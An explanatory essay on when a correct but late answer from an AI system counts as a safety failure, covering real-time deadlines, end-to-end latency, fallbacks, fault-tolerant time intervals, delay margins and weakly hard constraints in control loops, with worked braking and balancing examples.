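# When a correct answer that arrives too late counts as an AI safety failure

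## What does it mean for an answer to be too late?

Artificial intelligence systems now make many decisions that must take effect while events are unfolding, such as when a car is approaching a pedestrian or a patient's blood pressure is falling. In these situations, a correct answer can still fail if it arrives after the moment when it could have changed the outcome. Engineers who build real-time systems, which are computers that must respond to outside events within set time limits, call that moment the deadline.

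A car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 m in every 100 ms (a tenth of a second). If hard braking on a dry road slows the car by 7 m/s every second, it needs about 13.8 m to stop. When a van has stopped 20 m ahead, that leaves 6.2 m, or roughly 450 ms, for everything that has to happen before the brakes start slowing the car. If the correct decision, to brake, takes effect within 450 ms, there is no collision. If the same decision takes effect at 550 ms, the car hits the van at about 16 km/h, and at 650 ms, it hits the van at about 22 km/h.

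The deadline is the latest moment at which an answer can still have its intended effect. A system misses the deadline if its answer takes effect after that moment, or never. Whether a given computer misses its deadline depends heavily on where it is working. On a side street at 30 km/h, with the van at the same distance, the car would have about 1.8 s to spare, so a system that needs 600 ms would answer well in time, even though it would be too late on a main road.

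### Correctness includes time

Real-time engineers have long worked by the rule that a system's correctness depends on both the results it computes and when it produces them. Stankovic and Ramamritham (1990) define real-time systems this way in *What is Predictability for Real-Time Systems?* Buttazzo (2011) writes in *Hard Real-Time Computing Systems* that in critical applications a result that comes after its deadline is "not only late but wrong". He later applied the rule to neural networks in *Bridging AI with Real-Time Systems* (2024), using the example of a self-driving car that correctly predicts the movements of the people and vehicles around it, but too late to act on the prediction.

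Engineers want a real-time system to be predictable, meaning they can show at design time that it will meet its deadlines. People often confuse this with being fast. Buttazzo gives the example of a turtle, which is far slower than a cat but copes about as well with events in its own habitat as a cat does in its own. A faster schedule can even miss a deadline that a slower one meets. Shin and Ramanathan, in *Real-Time Computing* (1994), schedule the same six tasks on two processors in two ways. One schedule finishes all the work by time 26 but completes one task after its deadline of 16. The other takes until time 31 and meets every deadline. The first would probably be preferable in an office, but only the second would be acceptable in a braking system.

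As Stankovic and Ramamritham stress, such a guarantee always rests on assumptions, for instance about how much work will arrive and which parts may fail, and it does not hold when those assumptions are false.

### Hard, firm and soft deadlines

Some missed deadlines matter far more than others. A graph of an answer's value against its arrival time, which engineers call a time/utility function, shows the difference. The curve is level up to the deadline because an answer that arrives in time has its full value.

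After a soft deadline, the curve slopes down. A letter that appears on the screen half a second after the keystroke is annoying, but the typist still wants it. After a firm deadline, the curve drops straight to zero. In a video call, a frame that arrives after its turn is useless, so the software skips it and nobody is harmed. After a hard deadline, the curve drops below zero, because missing the deadline is a system failure and may do damage. Antilock brakes have hard deadlines. Shin and Ramanathan note that the car is likely to spin if the computer does not step in soon after a wheel locks.

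Writers use the term "hard deadline" differently, which can mislead readers. Stankovic and Ramamritham call a deadline hard whenever a late result has no value, and reserve "critical" for tasks whose lateness may be catastrophic. They complain that designers who treat every strict deadline as critical end up with overbuilt, inflexible systems. The reference page *Time/Utility Functions* likewise draws the traditional hard deadline as a step from 1 down to 0, which gives a useless answer and a disastrous one the same utility. Safety depends on distinguishing the two. Buttazzo, like Shin and Ramanathan, does so by calling a deadline "firm" when a late answer is useless and "hard" when it is disastrous.

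Even missing a firm deadline wastes resources. *Real-Time Systems*, an introductory page from Los Alamos National Laboratory, points out that a late result can be worse than none, because computing it tied up resources that other work could have used. Completing a task too early may be just as bad, according to *Real Time Concepts and Terms*, a set of course notes from Florida State University. A traffic light that turns green before the junction has cleared is one example.

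What kind of deadline a decision has depends on the effect it is supposed to have. If the car is braking to avoid the van, 450 ms is a hard deadline. If it is braking to limit injury, the benefit falls gradually with delay, and braking at 550 ms is still much better than not braking.

### Where the time goes

End-to-end latency is the time from the moment the evidence exists to the moment the action takes effect. It has five parts:

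- sensing, the time until the event shows up in the sensor data;
- queueing, the wait for a processor that is busy with something else;
- inference, the time the model itself spends computing an answer;
- transmission, the movement of data and commands between the parts of the system;
- actuation, the physical response, such as brake pressure building up.

A model's advertised speed normally covers only inference, which can be the smaller part of the total delay. In *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, He and Shi (2025) timed a full-size automated vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving program. The vehicle took 522 ms on average to get from perception to decision. Passing messages between software modules took 369 ms of that, which a faster model would not have reduced. When He and Shi moved the data through shared memory instead, the average total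 fell to 290 ms. They calculate that the time saved would shorten an emergency stop at 64 km/h by 4.1 m, though they did not measure this figure in braking trials.

Their measurement stops at the decision. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (Provost, Hawlader and colleagues, 2026) also covers the time until the car's steering wheel moves. The researchers put motion sensors on a remote driver's steering wheel and on that of the car it controlled. They added the steering delay, from the driver's turn of the wheel to the car's, to the video delay, from an event in front of the camera to its appearance on the driver's screen. Over commercial mobile networks, the total averaged about 500 ms. Up to 60% of it was the steering delay, which most earlier studies left out because they measured only from camera to screen. The car was parked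 throughout, so these figures do not cover the changes in network delay that come with driving.

Queueing is the least intuitive part, because it can cause missed deadlines even when a processor has time to spare. The University of Illinois lecture slides *Timing Guarantees* give the example of a robot with a single graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. Its braking task needs 2 ms of every 4, its steering task 4.5 ms of every 10, and its speed control 0.45 ms of every 15. Together they take up 98% of the chip's time. If the most frequent task gets priority, a common policy, braking takes 6 of the first 10 ms. Steering then misses its deadline because it gets only 4 of the 4.5 ms it needs.

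This problem can be fixed without adding hardware. If the chip always works on the task with the nearest deadline and can interrupt one task to start another, a standard theorem guarantees that all three will finish in time. AI software usually cannot interrupt tasks this way. Buttazzo observes that its developers had in mind applications where timing did not matter, so a neural network normally runs to the end once it has started, and an urgent task can have to wait for a trivial one to finish.

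Designers split the overall limit for the whole chain into smaller ones. Shin and Ramanathan describe an air-defence system that must destroy an incoming missile within 15 s of detecting it. To do this, it must identify the missile within 0.2 s and assign an interceptor within 5 s of detection, then launch the interceptor within another 0.5 s. Designers then split each of these limits into limits for the underlying programs.

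### Average and tail

All the measured delays above are averages, which are a poor guide to whether a system meets hard deadlines. That depends on the tail latency, the delay of the slowest answers, such as the slowest 1 in 100. *COLA* (2023), a paper on delay in driverless vehicles, quotes figures from commercial vehicles moving at 5.6 m/s, about 20 km/h. Such a vehicle can avoid an obstacle 5 m away at the average latency of 164 ms, but at a tail latency of 740 ms the obstacle has to be at least 8.3 m away. The vehicle would therefore usually avoid an obstacle 6 m away but occasionally hit it.

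Small chances of delay also add up over many steps. Suppose a task requires 100 steps, each on time in 99% of cases, and the delays are independent. The chance that every step is on time is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For that chance to reach 99%, each step would have to be on time in 99.99% of cases.

Assuming that misses are independent is convenient but often wrong, because an overloaded processor or a weak network signal slows many steps at once. Misses then come in bunches, so more than 37% of runs have none, while the bad runs have several together. Whether that is better or worse depends on whether the system can tolerate a single miss. The Florida State University notes show how a designer can write this into the requirement. For a control program with a limit of 50 ms, the requirement can be that no response ever exceeds the limit, that the probability of exceeding it stays below 0.2,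 or that at most one in any five consecutive responses exceeds it. The second and third versions allow some misses, but of those two only the third rules out bunches.

Rare delays are hard to find by testing. A timing fault that intensive tests had not found delayed the first flight of the space shuttle, at considerable cost. Buttazzo reports that a brief overload at start-up had a 1 in 67 chance of putting one of the redundant computers out of step with the others. Ten trial start-ups would have about an 86% chance of missing a fault that rare.

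### Fallbacks and stale answers

Some answers will be late whatever the designer does, so a system needs a simple, safe fallback for when no valid answer arrives in time. Stankovic and Ramamritham worked out when the fallback must start. If the deadline is *D* and the fallback takes time *C* to run, the main computation can continue until *D* − *C*. For example, if the braking car has 450 ms and its emergency-stop routine takes 100 ms, the car starts the emergency stop at 350 ms unless the main model has already produced a valid answer.

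The scheme gives up some of the main model's time, but nobody has to prove how long the main computation will take, which may be impossible for a complex program. Only the alternative, which can be small, needs such a proof. The scheme works only if a safe alternative exists. For critical tasks, which have no acceptable substitute, Stankovic and Ramamritham still require a full guarantee that the task finishes in time.

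With a fallback in place, a late answer that the system discards does little further harm. A stale answer can do more, because it was right for the situation the system observed, but the system acts on it after that situation has changed. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) describes this problem in computer vision. A camera records a car at point A, but by the time the software has processed the image and reported "car at A", the car is at B. In the paper's test set-up, each report stands until a new one replaces it, so the error keeps growing in the meantime.

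How much a delay matters depends on how fast things move. In 500 ms a pedestrian walks about 0.7 m, enough to step from the kerb into the path of a car. In 1991 the clock of a Patriot air-defence computer had drifted by 343 ms after some 100 hours of running. This was a timekeeping error rather than a slow computation, but it had the same effect. By Buttazzo's account, it put the predicted position of an incoming Scud missile off by 687 m, the computer classified the missile as a false alarm, and the missile fell on the Saudi city of Dhahran. In steering and other continuous control, a series of outdated corrections can make the system unstable.

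Software can easily detect a missing answer and switch to the fallback. But a stale answer has the same form as a fresh one, so software will act on it unless something marks its age. He and Shi therefore put a time stamp and a sequence number on every frame of sensor data and let new frames overwrite old ones, so that a module that has fallen behind skips to the newest frame. They call this "freshness over completeness". It keeps old data out of the model, but it cannot stop an answer from ageing while the model computes.

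Li and colleagues found that, because of that last kind of ageing, a processor sometimes does best to wait. Suppose a camera delivers a frame every 33 ms, the model needs 50 ms per frame, and the processor becomes free 30 ms after the latest frame came in. If it starts on that frame at once, its answer will be 80 ms old when it arrives. If it waits 3 ms for the next frame, the answer will arrive 3 ms later but be only 50 ms old.

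## When is lateness a safety failure and not just slow service?

A letter that appears late on a screen and a late brake command both miss their deadlines, but only the brake command can injure someone. To tell such cases apart, it helps to ask separately how the system failed and how much harm the failure did.

### Kinds of failure and degrees of harm

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. The information is wrong in a content failure and arrives too early or too late in a timing failure, so a correct answer that misses its deadline is a timing failure. When both content and timing are wrong, the service either becomes erratic or halts, and a halt with no output at all is a silent failure.

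Severity is measured on a separate scale. A failure is minor if the harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic if the harm is orders of magnitude larger. Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for the users and the environment. A system that answers late every hour is unreliable, but it is still safe if all its failures are minor.

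### How a hazard sets a deadline

Engineers who build cars and chemical plants work out deadlines from the harm they want to prevent. In cars, they use the fault-tolerant time interval, a term from ISO 26262, the international safety standard for vehicle electronics. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. The car has to detect the fault and reach a safe state before the interval ends, so detection time plus reaction time must be less than the interval (*Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures*, 2024). For example, if a steering fault could push a car out of its lane after 400 ms and the diagnostic software needs 150 ms to detect the fault, the reaction has to finish within the remaining 250 ms.

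*Leveraging Risk Tolerances and Simple Kinematics to Quantify Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Awowede and colleagues, 2021) calculates the interval from how far a truck may travel because of a malfunction before the risk becomes unreasonable. The interval is the time the truck takes to cover that distance. For example, a parked truck that starts to accelerate by itself at *a* = 1 m/s² covers a distance *d* in √(2*d*/*a*) seconds. The interval is therefore 1 s if half a metre is acceptable, and about 0.7 s if only a quarter of a metre is.

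The ISO definition covers electronic faults, so it does not strictly apply to a van that stops in the road. But the available time is calculated the same way, from when the danger arises to when harm can no longer be averted.

The process industry has a similar measure, the process safety time. A manual for an industrial controller, *Configuring the safety program*, describes it as the time the process "can be left to its own devices without creating a dangerous situation". Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate it with a simple formula:

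process safety time = (value at which the hazard occurs − value at which the alarm sounds) / rate of change

Akintoye and Harrow studied a plant where the gas leaving a compressor is normally at 62 °C. The alarm sounds at 80 °C, and the equipment is built for at most 120 °C. If the temperature rose by 10 °C a minute, an operator would have 4 minutes to act after the alarm. Real rates are not constant, so they checked each estimate in a simulation. In all three emergencies they simulated, the time available was well below the 20 to 30 minutes that an industry guideline recommends for an operator's response. They concluded that an alarm to an operator could not count as a layer of protection in those cases.

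The start and end of the interval matter. Under IEC 61511, the process industry standard, the interval starts at the original failure. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, starts it when the protective system trips, because nobody may know when the failure began. His version leaves out any time when the evidence existed but the system had not reacted to it. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* quotes a definition from a broader standard, IEC 61508, under which the interval ends when the protective action has to be complete. Ending it there is safer than ending it when the action starts, because a valve that only starts to close at the moment of the explosion cannot prevent it.

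Engineers also leave a margin, commonly by requiring the response to take less than half the process safety time. Dearden finds this rule somewhat arbitrary and calculates that it allows for a response that slows by about 7% a year for ten years, as a valve might when dirt builds up in it. AI systems can slow down much faster. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a study of language models that direct a humanoid robot, includes a session in which the typical response time rose from 17.6 s in the early turns to 85 s in the late ones, as the conversation grew and the system did not cache the earlier text.

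For a moving vehicle, the deadline changes from moment to moment. *SEO* (2023) computes a "safety expiration time" from the distance and direction of an obstacle and uses it as the deadline for the vehicle's neural networks, so they have less time when the obstacle is closer.

### Is every missed deadline a safety failure?

If timing is part of correctness, as Buttazzo and other real-time engineers hold, every missed deadline is a failure. In *Time for High Confidence Software Systems*, a set of slides from Berkeley, Lee wants timing to be "a correctness property not a performance property" of processors. The practical reason is that engineers specify and verify correctness, whereas they measure performance afterwards, and it can change with every new chip or software update. According to *Time in computing*, even ISO 26262, which includes time intervals, treats timing as a quality to measure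 and not as part of the formal definition of correct behaviour.

A late answer is a failure, but not necessarily a dangerous one. A skipped frame in a video call, for example, is a missed deadline but not a safety incident. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) counts exceeding the time limit even once as failure only in what it calls urgent computing, such as industrial safety monitoring. In other systems, delay mainly makes the service worse.

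The opposite view is that speed is a matter of capability, and that calling it safety makes the term too broad. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of safety benchmarks in general, offers the best support for this view. It found that many of these benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability across dozens of models, so a company could present ordinary progress as progress on safety. Speed seems easy to present this way, because companies already want faster models for commercial reasons, and a faster chip makes every answer arrive sooner, whether or not anyone's safety depends on it.

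One problem with leaving lateness out of AI safety on these grounds is that it conflicts with a published definition of the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. Making a braking decision arrive in time would qualify, even if it also made the product better.

More capable models are often slower. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared driving models on a benchmark scored from 0 to 100. Three older designs scored 83 to 88 and typically answered in 69 to 85 ms. Six larger models scored 89 to 91 but took between about 0.5 and 4 s. A developer who picked models by score alone would tend to get later answers. On this evidence, developers can't rely on ordinary progress in capability to prevent late answers.

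### What the fallback changes

A third view is that the danger depends on what the system does when it has no answer. Huang and colleagues tested this in simulated driving with a 500 ms limit, and had the car repeat its last command whenever a new plan was late. Two models, SimLingo and ORION, were too slow. With SimLingo, the car collided on 80 to 90% of routes. ORION needs about 1 s per plan, so it missed every deadline, and the car stayed at the starting point without crashing.

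In a further test, the researchers froze the camera image for up to 1 or 3 s at a time while the model kept planning with current data on the car's speed and position. Collisions stayed close to their normal level, unlike when the car acted on old commands.

Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm, and a model has to decide whether the arm should stop. The right answer is "stop" and the wrong answer is "carry on". The system discards any answer that arrives after the deadline and uses a fallback instead. The table shows the result under two fallbacks.

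| The model's answer | Harmless fallback: the arm stops | Harmful fallback: the arm keeps moving |
|---|---|---|
| Right and on time | No injury | No injury |
| Right and late | No injury | Injury |
| Wrong and on time | Injury | Injury |
| No answer | No injury | Injury |

The fallback determines what happens when the model's answer is late or missing, but it never runs when a wrong answer arrives on time. With the harmless fallback, the arm stops by default, so the model's "stop" adds nothing even when it is on time. The model is then useful only when nobody is near and the right answer is "carry on". If that answer is late, the factory loses some production.

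Mobile networks offer a real example of a harmless fallback. *The OCUDU dApp Platform* (2026) describes software that lets AI programs help run a radio network in time slots of half a millisecond. For one class of these programs, the software skips, discards or rolls back late results before they can affect the radio. For another class, it cannot cancel a computation that the graphics processor has already queued, so it uses late results that are otherwise valid. The table would not apply to this second class, because a late answer still takes effect.

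Whether a fallback is harmless also depends on where it happens. Analog Devices notes that stopping a large motor is usually safe, unless the motor is on an aeroplane in flight. A car standing still at the start of a test route endangers nobody, but stopping in a motorway lane may put people at risk. Because the fallback takes time to run, *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) calls for systems that detect a likely missed deadline while the computation is still running, early enough to switch to a safe fallback.

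### A test for a safety failure

These arguments can be combined into a test. A late answer is a safety failure if three things are true:

1. A hazard fixes the deadline. After a certain moment, it is too late to prevent injury or serious damage.
2. Something depends on the answer. No other safeguard would prevent the harm in time.
3. The default outcome is harmful. If the answer does not arrive, what the system does instead lets the harm happen.

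A slow chatbot that drafts letters doesn't meet the first condition, because nothing dangerous happens while its user waits. But this depends on the task, and the same model can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a speed benchmark for in-car computers, judges safety-critical tasks by the delay that 99.9% of answers stay within, but uses 90% for a language model on the grounds that its task is not safety-critical. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) tested language models on a different task, turning spoken remarks such as "You drive too aggressively" into commands for the car. One model took 17.5 s on average and 103 s at worst, which is unsuitable for real-time control, according to the study.

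A late stop command can meet all three conditions. Machine safety standards generally assume that people walk at 1.6 m/s. Someone 2 m outside a robot arm's reach can enter it in 1.25 s, so if the arm needs 0.3 s to brake, the command has to arrive within 0.95 s. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, the fastest language model typically took about 1.3 s to respond, and cloud-based models took around 4 to 6 s. If the arm keeps moving until the model responds, and nothing else can stop it, the delay is a safety failure.

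The study's remedy is to have simple monitors on the robot handle urgent stops and leave the language model with decisions that can wait for a turn of conversation. The model would be no faster, but nobody's safety would depend on its speed, so the second condition would no longer hold. The condition can also fail for other reasons. For example, a patient is not relying on a late sepsis alert if the doctor has already started treatment.

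If an order to buy shares arrives after the price has risen and only loses its owner money, the delay is a service failure, not a safety failure. The market sets a deadline, the owner depends on the order, and the default outcome is a loss, but the deadline comes from an opportunity to make a profit rather than from a hazard. Someone who follows Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition could argue that financial loss is also a harm. Excluding such losses is partly a convention, and it becomes harder to defend when late orders hurt people other than their owner.

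### Do deadlines reward hasty answers?

If a late answer counts as a failure, designers may prefer a fast model to a slower, more accurate one. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the system does when an answer is late. Suppose every wrong answer does harm, and a fast model is always on time but wrong in 10% of cases. A slower model is wrong in 2% of cases and late in 30%, and is just as likely to be late when its answer is right as when it is wrong.

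If the fallback is harmful, the slow model does harm whenever it is late or wrong, which is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 31.4% of cases, against 10% for the fast model. If the fallback is harmless, the slow model does harm only when it answers on time but wrongly, which is 0.70 × 0.02 = 1.4% of cases, while the fast model still does harm in 10%. The fast model is therefore safer only when the fallback is harmful.

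Lateness and quality are often linked because hard cases take longer. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) had the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 decide whether to accept or reject simulated laboratory samples. If no answer came within 2.1 s, the system rejected the sample. They scored each answer by how much better it was than rejecting, on a scale where correctly accepting a good sample scores about 1. When the model reasoned before answering, the late answers that the system discarded would have averaged about 0.25, while the punctual ones averaged only about 0.05.

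This is a real loss, but ignoring the deadline would not recover it, since the next step in the laboratory will go ahead anyway. The objection is stronger against limits that are stricter than the hazard requires. Waiting can also be dangerous, even when it is meant to prevent hasty errors. Uber had built a one-second wait into the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

### Who sets the deadline?

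Engineers can derive a deadline from a hazard only after someone has decided what counts as the hazard. ISO 26262 requires companies to identify the fault-tolerant time interval, but *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) reports that the standard gives very little guidance on how to do so. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues point out that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs but must use subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event starts. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, based on factors such as distance, relative speed and visibility, though people still have to choose the score at which the event begins.

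Sometimes an outside body sets the time limit. *GridPilot* (2026) describes a system that adjusts the power use of AI supercomputers to help stabilise the electricity grid. The rules of a Nordic grid service require the system to respond within 700 ms.

The maker of a general-purpose AI model usually can't set the deadline. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that safety belongs to a whole system in its environment, because that is where the hazards are. Since a general-purpose model may be used in many applications, they assign the hazard analysis to the developers of each application. By the same reasoning, those developers should set the deadline.

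Teams also have to check response time on their own equipment. In a road test by Huang and colleagues, a model called DriveVA took 1.03 s for inference, within the 1.2 s limit, but 1.5 s from camera to finished plan. The limit was cautious, at least for a car driving at no more than 4 m/s. Another model still completed the route when the researchers delayed its plans by an extra second. With two extra seconds, the safety driver had to take over on both trips.

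A time limit can also be too long. If a developer allows 600 ms for the car that has only 450 ms to spare, an answer at 550 ms meets the specification, but the car still hits the van. Avižienis and colleagues call such a limit a specification fault, and they still count the result as a system failure.

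## How much delay can a control system tolerate?

A car that brakes for a van makes one decision with one deadline, but many other machines need to make a steady stream of small decisions. A hovering drone, for example, adjusts its motors many times a second, and one late adjustment usually does no harm. The safety of such a machine depends on how much delay and how many missed deadlines it can tolerate before it goes out of control.

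### Feedback loops

These machines work as feedback loops. A sensor measures the machine's state, a computer compares it with the target and works out a command, and a motor or valve carries the command out. This cycle repeats, and the time from the start of one cycle to the start of the next is the period.

Suppose a drone hovers 40 cm below its target height, and each period it is commanded to move by the error its sensor measures. If commands take effect at once, the drone reaches the target after one period and stays there. If they take effect one period late, the drone climbs 40 cm to the target, but the next command is also "climb 40 cm" because it is based on a measurement taken before the climb. The drone ends up 40 cm too high, then keeps swinging between 40 cm too high and 40 cm too low. Each command is a stale answer, correct for the height the sensor measured but applied one period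 late.

A controller's gain is the size of its correction relative to the error, and a controller with a lower gain tolerates the same delay better. If the drone corrects only half of the measured error in each period, it goes from 40 cm too low to 20 cm too low, reaches the target, overshoots by 10 cm and then settles. If it corrects more than the full error, the swings keep growing, which engineers call instability.

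### The delay margin

The delay margin is the extra delay a control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. Engineers can calculate it for a simple linear loop, in which doubling the error doubles the response, if the delay is constant.

The calculation treats a disturbance as a mixture of smooth oscillations. Each oscillation comes back around the loop as a correction that lags behind it and may be larger or smaller. A lag of half a cycle, or 180°, makes the correction push in the same direction as the error. If the correction is also as large as the original oscillation, the oscillation never dies out.

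Two numbers show how close a loop is to this point. The gain crossover frequency is the frequency at which an oscillation comes back at exactly its original size. The phase margin, according to the course page *stability margins*, is how much more lag the loop can take at that frequency before it reaches the boundary of stability. A delay of τ seconds does not change an oscillation's size, but at a frequency of ω radians per second it adds a lag of ωτ radians. The limit is therefore:

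delay margin = phase margin (in radians) / gain crossover frequency (in radians per second)

For example, a phase margin of 60° is 1.05 radians. Dividing that by a gain crossover frequency of 10 radians per second gives a delay margin of 105 ms. An oscillation at that frequency takes 628 ms per cycle, and 60° is a sixth of a cycle, which also gives 105 ms.

The 105 ms comes on top of any delay the designer has already included. If an engineer replaced a nearly instant calculation in this loop with an AI model that takes 80 ms, the loop would stay stable, but only about 14° of the phase margin would remain, so the machine would swing for a while after every disturbance. If the model took 120 ms, the swings would grow until the machine hit a physical limit, even if the model computed every command correctly.

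A higher gain usually makes a machine respond faster but tolerate less delay. A companion page, *Delay and delay margin*, gives the example of a loop with a phase margin of about 100° at 0.5 radians per second, which can tolerate 3.49 s of delay. Multiplying the gain by ten moves the crossover to about 5 radians per second and cuts the phase margin to about 85°, so the delay margin falls to 0.3 s. Some loops have such a low gain that every oscillation comes back smaller than it started. These loops have no gain crossover frequency, and no amount of delay makes them unstable. A designer who has to use a slow model can therefore lower the gain, but the machine will then correct errors slowly.

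The formula assumes a constant delay, but *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, points out that a learned controller's inference time may vary. Most answers may then arrive in time while a few miss the deadline.

### What happens after a missed deadline

Many digital controllers compute a command during one period and apply it at the start of the next. This makes the delay constant, so the designer can allow for it. A computation misses its deadline if it hasn't finished by the end of its period.

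Maggio, Hamann and colleagues (2020) explain why industrial products miss deadlines in *Control-System Stability Under Consecutive Deadline Misses Constraints*. To save money, companies often aim to keep processors busy more than 80% of the time and plan for average running times plus a safety margin. A short overload can then cause several misses in a row.

The motor needs a command even when the computer has not produced a new one. Engineers usually either hold the last command or set the command to zero. Holding makes sense for a helicopter keeping its height in wind, because the wind is probably still blowing. Setting the command to zero makes sense for a robot following a path if its commands are only corrections, since a robot on its path needs none.

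The designer also has to decide what to do with the late computation. The computer can cancel it and restart with a fresh measurement, or let it finish and use the result one or more periods late. Maggio and colleagues calculated how many misses in a row two systems can tolerate under each combination of choices. One is a mathematical model of an unstable machine, like a Segway that has to balance, with a period of 10 ms. The other is an electric power-steering motor, which is stable even without control and has a period of 10 µs (a hundred-thousandth of a second).

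| After a miss | Balancing machine | Steering motor |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last command, cancel the late computation | 5 misses | 2 misses |
| Hold the last command, let the computation finish | 2 misses | 1 miss |
| Set the command to zero, cancel the late computation | 1 miss | any number |
| Set the command to zero, let the computation finish | 1 miss | 17 misses |

The balancing machine starts to fall when the command is zero, so holding the last command is better. The steering motor settles by itself when the command is zero, but an outdated command keeps driving it.

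Cancelling a late computation does at least as well as finishing it in every row of the table, because the finished result would be based on an old measurement. But cancelling is often impractical. Maggio and colleagues note that the controller may already have changed some of its internal data, and that undoing those changes is risky. If unusual sensor readings made the computation slow, the next one will start from similar readings and may also be late.

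### Weakly hard constraints

*Weakly hard real-time systems* (Bernat, Burns and Llamosi, 2001) observed that most systems with hard deadlines can miss some of them, provided the misses follow a known and predictable pattern. The paper proposed weakly hard constraints, which set a precise limit on the misses. The most common type allows at most *m* misses in any *k* consecutive periods. The Florida State University requirement that at most one in any five responses may be late is a constraint of this type, with *m* = 1 and *k* = 5. Another type limits only the number of misses in a row.

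*Global Scheduling of Weakly-Hard Real-Time Tasks using Job-Level Priority Classes* (2024) applies such constraints to CALLISTO, a reusable rocket that the French, German and Japanese space agencies are developing. The rocket's engineers consider its control programs robust enough that an occasional missed deadline makes a negligible difference.

The two sequences below, each with 4 misses (✗) in 20 periods, show how much harm bunches of misses can do:

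- scattered: ✗✓✓✓✓ ✗✓✓✓✓ ✗✓✓✓✓ ✗✓✓✓✓
- clustered: ✗✗✗✗✓ ✓✓✓✓✓ ✓✓✓✓✓ ✓✓✓✓✓

Suppose a bump tilts a balancing robot by 2°. The tilt grows by 30% in each period with a miss and shrinks by 40% in each period without one, and the robot cannot recover from more than 5°. In the scattered sequence, the tilt reaches 2.6° after the first miss and then falls to about 0.3° before the next. In the clustered sequence, it reaches 2 × 1.3⁴, or about 5.7°, after four misses in a row, and the robot falls over. A limit of one miss in any five periods would rule out the clustered sequence while still allowing the scattered one.

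### Testing for stability

Maggio and colleagues also test whether a system stays stable when it can miss several deadlines in a row. They break every sequence into blocks, each consisting of some misses followed by one period without a miss. For the same robot, a block with one miss multiplies the tilt by 1.3 × 0.6 = 0.78, so the tilt shrinks. A block with two misses multiplies it by 1.3² × 0.6 = 1.014, so the tilt slowly grows if such blocks keep coming. The robot is therefore stable if it never misses more than one deadline in a row, but not if it can miss two.

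Real machines have several changing quantities, such as angle and speed, so matrices replace these numbers, and the order of the blocks matters. The test then uses the joint spectral radius, which is the highest long-run average growth per block that any permitted sequence can produce. The system is stable exactly when this figure is below 1. It generally can't be computed exactly, so Maggio and colleagues calculate a lower and an upper bound. For the balancing machine with hold and cancel, the upper bound is 0.935 if up to five misses in a row are possible, which proves stability. With six, the bounds are 0.891 and 1.005, which neither prove stability nor rule it out. With eight, the lower bound is above 1, so at least one permitted sequence makes the machine unstable.

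A system that passes this test for *m* misses in a row is also stable under any constraint that allows at most *m* misses in *k* periods. A system that fails the test may still be stable under such a constraint, because a limit over a long window can rule out harmful sequences that a limit on consecutive misses permits. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) therefore extends the method to limits over a window.

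But stability describes long-run behavior, and a machine can fail before then. If the clustered sequence above repeated forever, the robot would be stable according to the equations, because each group of 16 periods without a miss more than cancels the growth. The robot would still fall in the fourth period. In a study of bursts of misses, Cervin and Maggio argue that engineers should also check how a system performs during a burst and recovers afterward.

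Designers may accept some missed deadlines because meeting every one on the same processor may require a longer period between the controller's runs. Maggio and colleagues expect a controller with a much longer period to perform dramatically worse than one that runs often and sometimes misses a deadline.

### A pendulum experiment

In *A Controller Synthesis Framework for Weakly-Hard Control Systems*, Seidel, Maggio and Allgöwer (2026) tested these ideas on a real pendulum, a rod that a motor has to keep balanced upright. The controller ran every 5 ms, and they made it miss up to three deadlines in any five. After a miss, the motor held the last command. They ran each version 100 times, for about two minutes each time.

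A standard controller, designed without misses in mind, kept the rod upright only 23% of the time, while one designed for this constraint did so almost 100% of the time. The second controller tracks recent misses and reacts more strongly after them. After three misses in a row, its response to the rod's angle is more than twice as strong as usual.

In these runs, the controller had a 50% chance of missing a deadline whenever the constraint allowed it. The standard controller did better when it missed every deadline it was allowed to miss, which produced a regular pattern of three late periods and two on time. It then kept the rod upright 52% of the time. Long runs of misses are dangerous, but irregular runs can be worse than regular ones. Maggio and colleagues had found something similar in their calculations, where some systems were stable if the longest run of misses kept repeating but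 unstable if runs of different lengths were mixed.

The pendulum also complicates the choice between hold and zero. Zero can work well even though the pendulum, like the balancing machine, falls over without control, which might seem to favor hold. With zero as the fallback, the same standard controller kept the rod upright 98% of the time while now allowed to miss up to seven deadlines in any ten, again with a 50% chance of each permitted miss. This fell to 18% when the controller missed every deadline it was allowed to miss. Seidel and colleagues conclude that the better choice depends heavily on the system.

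### Robots that use learned models

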